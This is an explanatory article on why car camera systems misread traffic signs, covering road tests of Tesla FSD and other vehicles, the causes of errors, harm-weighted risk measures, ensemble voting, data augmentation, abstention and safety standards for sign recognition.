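Belgian officials planned a much longer, 5,000 km test of FSD. According to EVwire, it was meant to include bicycle streets, marked cycle lanes, the detection of built-up areas, supplementary signs and roadworks. The Flemish mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, announced that the driving was complete and that her administration was examining the file. If the file separates errors by sign, it could provide better evidence on cycle signs than the six streets in Brussels.

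Other European objections to FSD concern speeding, which is not necessarily a sign-reading error, since a car can read a sign correctly and still speed if its software allows a margin above the limit. New Mobility News' *La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla* (2026) reports that Sweden's transport administration asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla disables a feature that lets the car exceed posted limits. France objected that FSD might drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, according to New Mobility News.

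In March 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration upgraded an investigation into FSD that is more relevant to cameras, although it isn't about signs. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the agency is examining whether the software detects reduced visibility from glare, dust or other obstructions in the air and warns the driver. The upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

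The same weakness would affect sign reading, because a system that doesn't detect that its view is poor can't warn the driver that it may have misread or missed a sign. EU rules require ISA to show a failure warning when something blocks a sensor, except when the cause is temporary, such as sun glare.

Tesla's safety figures don't measure how often its cars misread signs. *Article 39*, Tesla's collection of evidence for European regulators, compares collision rates by type of road, by period, and by whether FSD or a person was driving. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies don't control for weather or lighting. Even a low collision rate would be weak evidence that the cars read signs well, because most misread signs don't lead to a crash.

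### One wrong number, many causes

Drivers can't tell from a wrong speed limit what caused the error. Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě* describes several causes, based mainly on an interview and a test drive with Hana Stolařová, who leads sign-reading development at the car-parts supplier Valeo. The table combines her examples with others from road tests.

| Cause | Example | Did the camera read correctly? |
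|---|---|---|
| Misread sign | New Swedish warning for children taken for roadworks | No |
| Object that isn't a road sign | "100" sticker on a bus | Yes, but it should have ignored it |
| Sign for another place | Limit from a car park kept on the open road | Probably |
| Outdated map or software | New 150 km/h limit ignored | Possibly |
| Rule without a sign | Limit that ends at a junction | Yes |
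| Later step overrides the sign | 30 km/h replaced by 50 km/h in Brussels | Yes |

#### Camera errors

The Swedish error was a clear confusion between two classes. After Sweden slightly changed the running children on its warning sign, a Volvo's camera misread them as roadworks, and the developers had to add the new drawing to the system. Similarly, models in the Austrian pictogram study labelled most redrawn children warnings as cyclist crossings.

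Manufacturers warn of many conditions that can stop the camera from reading signs correctly. According to Jalopnik, Mazda lists rain, snow, glare, a dirty or foggy windscreen, and driving into or out of a tunnel. The camera may also miss signs that are damaged, hidden, or mounted too high or too low. Heavy luggage can interfere too, because it lowers the back of the car and tilts the camera upwards. These lists help explain errors, but they don't give failure rates, and most of the conditions would affect any sign class.

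During the test drive in Prague, the system displayed 100 km/h in the city after the car passed a bus with that number on a sticker. It read the number correctly but mistook the sticker for a road sign that applied to the car. Early systems often made this mistake with the "80" stickers on lorries, and Stolařová was surprised to see it again. The error did not recur on a second drive, after she had worked on her laptop for a while. The same system had correctly read a bent 20 km/h sign with a badly faded red border, so damage to a sign isn't always the biggest problem.

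#### Signs for another road or vehicle

A camera can also read a real sign that does not apply to the car. OKdiario describes a Citroën C5 Aircross that displayed 5 mph for more than three miles after leaving a car park. Signs for side streets and slip roads can cause the same problem, as can a speed limit for lorries if the camera reads the number but misses the small plate below it that shows a lorry.

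Developers can reduce these errors by focusing the system on one part of the scene, but this can cause other errors. Stolařová explains that her team concentrates on signs on the right to avoid advertisements and signs that vandals have turned round. In Germany and some other countries, however, the sign for the end of a town is often on the left, so the system may miss it.

#### Maps and rules without signs

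Stolařová says that most maps don't update online, so they can be out of date even in a new car. Auto.cz journalists found that a new Fiat Panda and a new Audi Q7 both ignored the 150 km/h limit on the Czech D3 motorway. Czech law had previously allowed no more than 130 km/h, so the older data didn't allow for a higher limit. Al-Ani's proposed filter for impossible limits would cause the same error if manufacturers didn't keep it up to date.

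In the Czech Republic and Poland, a speed limit ends at the next junction even without a sign, but in Germany and Austria it continues past the junction. Slovakia will switch to the German rule in April 2029. A camera can't detect the end of a Czech limit when there is no sign, so the car warns a driver who is no longer speeding. The system could use map data to detect when the car has passed a junction, but according to Stolařová, manufacturers don't ask for this function.

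The introduction to the EU regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) addresses part of the problem by encouraging member states to place numerical speed limit signs correctly and to mark the start and end of every speed zone. It also mentions junctions and merging roads.

Other speed limits apply only at certain times, such as those in Australian school zones. During 100 days of driving with Tesla's FSD, a researcher at the University of Queensland (2026) had to intervene more than 90% of the time when the car reached one of these limits. The number on such a sign may be easy to read, but the car also has to read the hours, compare them with the clock and determine whether it is a school day. The intervention rate is one of the clearest road results for a particular kind of sign, but it measures whether the car applied the rule, and the camera may have read everything correctly.

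#### Telling the causes apart

Testers can tell some of these causes apart without access to the car's software. If the display changes before the sign comes into view, or when there is no sign nearby, the map or a default limit is probably responsible. If the car gets the same sign right at noon and wrong at dusk, the camera is the more likely cause. If the car shows a limit that appears on a passing lorry but on no sign along the route, it has probably read a sticker on the lorry. Testing two cars on the same route, as Johanna.be did, helps show whether the signs are at fault.

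These methods work for speed limits because the car displays a number that testers can check. But a car may recognise a cycle-track sign and have no dashboard icon for it, so the driver couldn't tell a correct reading from a missed sign. Testers would need a record of how the software labelled each sign, as Zhao and colleagues had in their campus trial.

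## From recognition errors to safety requirements

Even a complete record of a car's wrong labels wouldn't show which errors matter most. A car that mistakes a warning of children for a warning of cyclists should be cautious either way. If it reads a 20 km/h limit as 70 km/h, it may drive at more than three times the legal speed. Under hard braking (7 m/s²), it needs about 27 m to stop from 70 km/h, compared with about 2 m from 20 km/h, not counting reaction time.

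Errors on the hardest class can be nearly harmless. "No entry for cycles" doesn't apply to cars, so a car that never recognised it would break no rule by driving on. The blue cycle-track disc matters more, because cars may not use the track, but a kerb often also separates the track from the road.

### A formula for risk

The risk from sign-reading errors depends on how often a car meets each sign, how often it takes that sign for another, and how much harm the confusion does:

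risk = sum of f(A) × p(B | A) × h(A, B) over all pairs of classes A and B

Here f(A) is the number of times the car meets sign A, p(B | A) is the share of those signs that it labels B, and h(A, B) is the average harm from one such error. "No sign" can be one of the classes, so the sum can include missed signs and false alarms.

The numbers in the next table are invented. A car meets 10,000 signs and makes only two kinds of error.

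| True sign | Label | Times met | Confusion rate | Errors | Harm per error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning: children | Warning: cyclists | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 20 km/h limit | 70 km/h limit | 200 | 1% | 2 | 100 | 200 |

Reading a 20 as a 70 happens 25 times less often than swapping the warnings but adds four times as much risk. This comparison depends on the harm scores, which are the least certain numbers here. If the speed-limit error were only 25 times as harmful as the warning error, the two risks would be equal.

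The car's average accuracy is 99.48%. Suppose a software update halves the number of swapped warnings to 25 but raises the number of 20 km/h signs read as 70 km/h from two to six. Accuracy improves to 99.69%, but the risk rises from 250 to 625. The danger isn't visible in per-class accuracy either, which is now 97% for the 20 km/h limit and 97.5% for the children warning. If the car had read the same six signs as 30 km/h, all these accuracy figures would be the same, but the harm would be much smaller.

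### Grading confusions by danger

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, by Linyun Gao, Qiang Wen and Fumio Machida, applies a similar formula to the German benchmark. The researchers graded every possible confusion among the 43 classes using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and rates each one.

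| Level | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No safety risk | Pedestrian crossing read as school crossing | 0 |
| 1 | Minor effects, accident unlikely | 60 km/h limit read as "go right" | 1 |
| 2 | Possible serious accident | 30 km/h limit read as 80 km/h | 10 |

The risk score is the total score of all errors divided by the number of test images. The safety score is 1 / (1 + risk), so a system with no dangerous errors scores 100%.

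Reading a 120 km/h limit as 60 is also a level 2 error, presumably because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Some other grades are debatable. For example, a stop sign read as a general danger warning is graded level 0, although the car might not stop. The analysis also lists failures such as late or missing output, but the score counts only confusions. The analysis uses the benchmark's mix of signs as a proxy for how often a car meets each one.

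### Voting among networks

Gao, Wen and Machida then tested whether several networks together make fewer dangerous errors than one. They trained three well-known designs, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same images. They used half of the benchmark's test images to set the weights and the other half to measure the results. Their preferred rule, weighted soft voting, has four steps:

1. Calculate each network's risk score on the first half of the test images.
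2. Give each network a weight in inverse proportion to its risk, and scale the weights to add up to 1. AlexNet received 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573.
3. For each new image, multiply every network's class probabilities by its weight.
4. Add up the results for each class and output the class with the highest total.

Suppose the three networks, in that order, assign a 20 km/h sign probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 for "20", and the remaining probability to "70". A majority vote outputs "70" because two of the three networks favour it. Adding the probabilities without weights also gives "70", by 1.7 to 1.3. With the weights, the result is "20", by 0.59 to 0.41.

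| System | Accuracy | Level 1 errors | Level 2 errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 27 | 17 | 96.98% |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 56 | 17 | 96.69% |
| Probabilities, no weights | 98.32% | 47 | 14 | 97.12% |
| Probabilities, risk-based weights | 98.40% | 24 | 11 | 97.92% |
| Probabilities, weights chosen by GPT-4o | 98.50% | 42 | 13 | 97.35% |

The last two rows are a real example of the most accurate weights not being the safest. The weights chosen by the language model GPT-4o gave the highest accuracy, but the risk-based weights led to fewer errors at both dangerous levels, so the risk-based weights would be safer whatever scores the researchers had assigned to levels 1 and 2.

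The gain over a single good network is uncertain. On a second random split of the same test images, risk-based weights reduced level 2 errors only from 16 to 14, and level 1 errors rose from 25 to 28. A random split puts images of the same physical sign in both halves, so the weights may partly fit the signs used to test them. One badly lit sign could also account for the difference of six errors in the first split.

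Weighting the votes doesn't help when each network casts a single vote and one network has more than half of the total weight, because that network always wins. EfficientNetB0 has a weight of 0.573, so the weighted vote should always match its predictions. Their results are identical in the second split but differ slightly in the first, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

The researchers also attacked the networks with small pixel changes calculated to cause errors. Under one strong attack, EfficientNetB0 alone made 118 level 2 errors. Risk-based weights reduced that number to 48, while a majority vote among the three networks raised it to 338. When all three disagreed, the majority system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest network. Adding networks can therefore make a system more dangerous if the voting rule is poor.

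### Many images of the same sign

A carmaker could reply that errors in single images hardly matter, because the car takes many images of each sign. If each image has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong only when at least three are wrong:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

That is about 43 times better than a single image. But if the 5% consists of signs that glare or damage makes unreadable in every image, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time. If 1% of signs are unreadable in every image and independent errors on the others bring the error rate per image to 5%, the majority is wrong about 1.1% of the time, almost entirely because of the unreadable signs.

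In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested voting on series of ten images from the German benchmark. They added rain, haze, darkness, dirt and other damage in realistic combinations, based on weather records and street locations. Their network misread 7.89% of the single images, and the vote after ten images was wrong in 3.69% of cases. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong in less than 0.06% of cases.

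The researchers kept most of the damage constant within each series, which made its errors more alike. This is realistic for dirt on a sign or a steamed-up lens, but the exact result depends on how common such conditions are. Groß and colleagues also found that multiplying the error probabilities of successive images, as if the errors were independent, made the system badly overconfident.

Extra images of a sign help most when it is hard to recognize only because it is far away, since later images show more detail. They help less when the classifier has learned the wrong cue or was not trained on that country's version of the sign, because it can then repeat the same error until the vehicle reaches the sign.

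### More images of rare signs

Developers can also try to improve the classifier on hard classes by training it on more examples of them. In *Fully Automated Traffic Sign Substitution in Real-World Images for Large-Scale Data Augmentation*, Horn and Houben replaced the signs in real photographs with generated ones that kept the original angle, lighting and blur. They used these images to bring every class in their training set up to 1,110 examples.

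The weaker groups gained most. Accuracy rose from 78.16% to 83.16% on warnings and from 80.87% to 86.34% on derestriction signs, while it stayed at 94.37% on the blue direction signs. Overall accuracy rose from 88.01% to 89.75%. The researchers chose an older type of classifier, which used edge directions, so that it wouldn't adapt to flaws in the generated images. A modern network would start from a much higher accuracy and have less room to improve.

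Adding too many examples of one class can reduce accuracy on others. When Horn and Houben replaced 210 real images of the lorry ban with 5,000 generated ones, accuracy on that sign rose from 97.18% to 100%, but accuracy on the sign that ends an overtaking ban fell from 84.85% to 63.64%, which matches a drop from 28 to 21 correct answers out of 33. Horn and Houben attribute the drop to the uneven numbers of images per class.

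More recent image generators can add a rare sign to a street scene. In *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the generator a text label, an official drawing of the sign in the scene's colours, and the same drawing tilted to match the original sign. They added the generated images to a Chinese training set and measured average precision on 19 rare classes, treated as one class.

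With all the real training data, the generated images raised this score by a factor of 1.23. With only a tenth of the real data, the factor was 7.40, but the score rose only from about 1.4% to 10.7%, which is still very poor. Simply pasting existing signs into new scenes did about as well with the same tenth of the data, reaching 11.1%. Average precision on 14 common classes barely changed, at 96.6% without the generated images and 96.3% with them.

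Generated signs can also teach the network errors. In a test of image quality, text-recognition software read the intended characters on 91.1% of the repainted signs that carried digits. Li and colleagues consider a sign with a wrong digit worse than no extra sign, because it trains the network on a false label. Developers could filter out many of the signs with wrong digits, since the software gave them much lower confidence scores. The generator covers only warnings and speed limits, so the study doesn't show whether the method would help with cycle-track discs.

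### Abstaining when unsure

A classifier can decline to answer instead of giving its best guess. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. An input may be ambiguous, such as a blurred number that could be 30 or 80, or it may be unlike the training data, such as a sign with a new national design. A low top probability can reveal ambiguity, but a network may classify an unfamiliar sign with high confidence, so the system needs a separate check for novelty.

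The threshold for abstaining should depend on harm as well as confidence. Suppose abstaining has a harm of 2 on the scale used earlier. If the classifier gives "70" a probability of 90% and "20" a probability of 10%, outputting "70" has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the system should abstain. If the classifier gives the two warnings probabilities of 60% and 40%, outputting the more likely one has an expected harm of 0.4, so the system should output it. A single confidence threshold of 80% would give the wrong result in both cases. This method needs accurate probabilities, but networks are often overconfident in bad weather.

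Groß and colleagues measured how often a system could give a dependable answer. They added a separate program that estimates the chance of error from conditions such as rain and dirt, and from how consistently the network has labelled the series of images so far. In 65.9% of cases, it could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. A car that accepted only these readings would have none in about a third of cases. The guarantee holds only if conditions on the road resemble those in the data used to calibrate the program.

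*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) judges an abstaining classifier by its *coverage*, which is the share of inputs it answers, and its accuracy on those inputs. Both measures can hide poor performance on a hard class. For example, a system that abstains on 9 of 900 easy signs and 41 of 100 hard ones has an overall coverage of 95%, but it covers only 59% of the hard signs. Its accuracy could still look excellent because the signs it abstains on are not counted.

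*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) raises the same problem for driver-monitoring systems, where a model that does well on average can fail on unusual groups. It also argues that missing a dangerous state can be more harmful than abstaining. For signs, the consequences of abstaining depend on what the car does next. A speed display can go blank and notify the driver, as the EU speed-assistance rules require. A driverless car must instead slow down or assume the stricter rule, which would also be dangerous if it happened too often.

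### Maps and other road cues

Glare doesn't affect a map, so a map can correct errors that appear in every camera image. Suppose the camera gets 5% of speed limits wrong and the map gets 3% wrong, independently. Both are wrong only 0.15% of the time, but exactly one is wrong 7.7% of the time, and the system then has to choose between them. A wrong choice can turn a correct reading into an error, as may have happened with Tesla's 30 km/h readings in Brussels.

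The road tests of finished cars can't show how many sign errors maps correct, because they measured only the displayed limit.

Other features of the road can help a vehicle check its reading of a sign. A 70 km/h limit is unlikely on a narrow street with parked cars and speed bumps, and a painted bicycle or a kerb can support an uncertain reading of a cycle-track sign. These cues help only if they remain visible in conditions that hide the sign. Fresh snow may cover both the sign and the road marking, and low sun may prevent the camera from detecting either. Developers would need to test sign recognition and the cues together in such conditions, because separate tests would overstate the benefit of the cues.

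### Clearer signs

Road authorities could also change the signs. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) used software to choose new pictograms and colours for seven signs, including the cyclist-crossing warning. They mainly wanted to resist deliberate attacks, and they trained their networks on attacked images. They produced one set of signs to resist small changes across the whole image and another to resist stickers.

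| Signs | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, network trained against small changes | 87.84% | 49.25% | 94% |
| Redesigned against small changes | 93.47% | 74.43% | 90% |
| Original, network trained against stickers | 95.81% | 67.53% | 94% |
| Redesigned against stickers | 97.11% | 83.86% | 93% |

Even without an attack, the networks recognised the new signs more easily. People found them only slightly harder to recognise, but they had seen a key to the signs beforehand. However, all the images were synthetic, and most of the benefit came from giving the pictograms different colours. It is easy to find different colours for seven signs but not for 200, and the signs would depend more on colour, which fades in sunlight and disappears in poor light.

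*RED* (2024) instead proposes signs with patterns that identify the class in each small area, so a classifier doesn't depend on a single area that a sticker can cover. In tests with stickers on physical versions of signs from the German benchmark, accuracy was 99% for these designs and 75% for the current ones.

These results seem to conflict with the conclusion of Maletzky and colleagues that signs should be designed for people. But Maletzky and colleagues used only conventional designs, while the two newer studies made larger changes and tested resistance to attacks. A modest redesign could still help with a specific confusion, as the bolder zebra crossing in the pictogram study probably did, but it would take effect slowly because countries take years to replace their signs.

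### What safety standards ask

The main vehicle safety standards require developers to identify hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't set a required accuracy for any sign class. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken camera connection or a software bug. Developers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and by how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

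A classifier can misread a sign even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this case. Developers who follow it look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun on a speed limit sign, reduce the risk, and test for situations they hadn't foreseen. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including training and testing data.

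Under this approach, a developer could justify a high error rate on a sign if the errors were harmless, but would have to address a dangerous confusion even if it were rare. The weakness is that the developer largely decides which confusions to examine and how much harm to assign to each. Outsiders can't easily check these decisions unless the developer publishes them.

European law on artificial intelligence is similarly general. Sielemann and colleagues quote the March 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, under which datasets should be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible free of errors". For car components, the act leaves most detailed requirements to separate rules on vehicle approval. A dataset that represents the road accurately can still contain too few cycle-track signs to measure how well a car recognizes them.

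### Minimum accuracy for each class

Regulators could require a minimum accuracy for every sign class, as well as a good average, so that developers could not offset poor results on rare signs with good results on common ones. In the baseline test by Horn and Houben, the classifier was 88.01% accurate overall but recognised the pedestrian warning only 28.12% of the time. With a published minimum, drivers and cyclists would also know what they can rely on, and the minimum would be easier to check than a developer's own risk analysis.

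The same result shows how hard such a rule would be to enforce. The 28.12% matches nine correct answers out of 32 images, which probably show only two physical signs. Li and colleagues had between one and 13 test examples of each rare class and pooled the classes because separate scores would have been statistically meaningless.

To show with 95% confidence that a car misreads less than 1% of the signs in a class, testers need about 300 different signs and no errors. A car with a true error rate of 0.5% would still fail this test 78% of the time. Allowing a few errors would require more signs. Generated images could supply any number of examples, and the German set by Sielemann and colleagues already has 500 for each of 211 classes. But the researchers warn that images for testing must meet a much higher standard than images for training, because errors on them have to predict errors on real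 roads.

Setting the same minimum for every class would also treat harmless and dangerous errors alike. Developers might spend months improving the recognition of "no entry for cycles" when the same work could have prevented more speed limits of 20 from being read as 70. They could also meet the minimum by merging difficult classes, for example by treating cycle tracks and shared paths as one sign.

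A better rule would set a limit for each group of dangerous errors and measure those errors at the output of the whole system. One limit could cover every case in which a car uses a speed limit at least 20 km/h too high, whichever signs are involved. Another could cover every missed or misread sign that lets a car enter a road or track closed to it, including a cycle track. Grouping errors by consequence would give testers more signs for each limit, and a developer couldn't meet a limit just by doing well on harmless classes. Regulators would still need to set a minimum number of examples of each sign within a group, or good results on common speed limits could hide a failure on rare ones.
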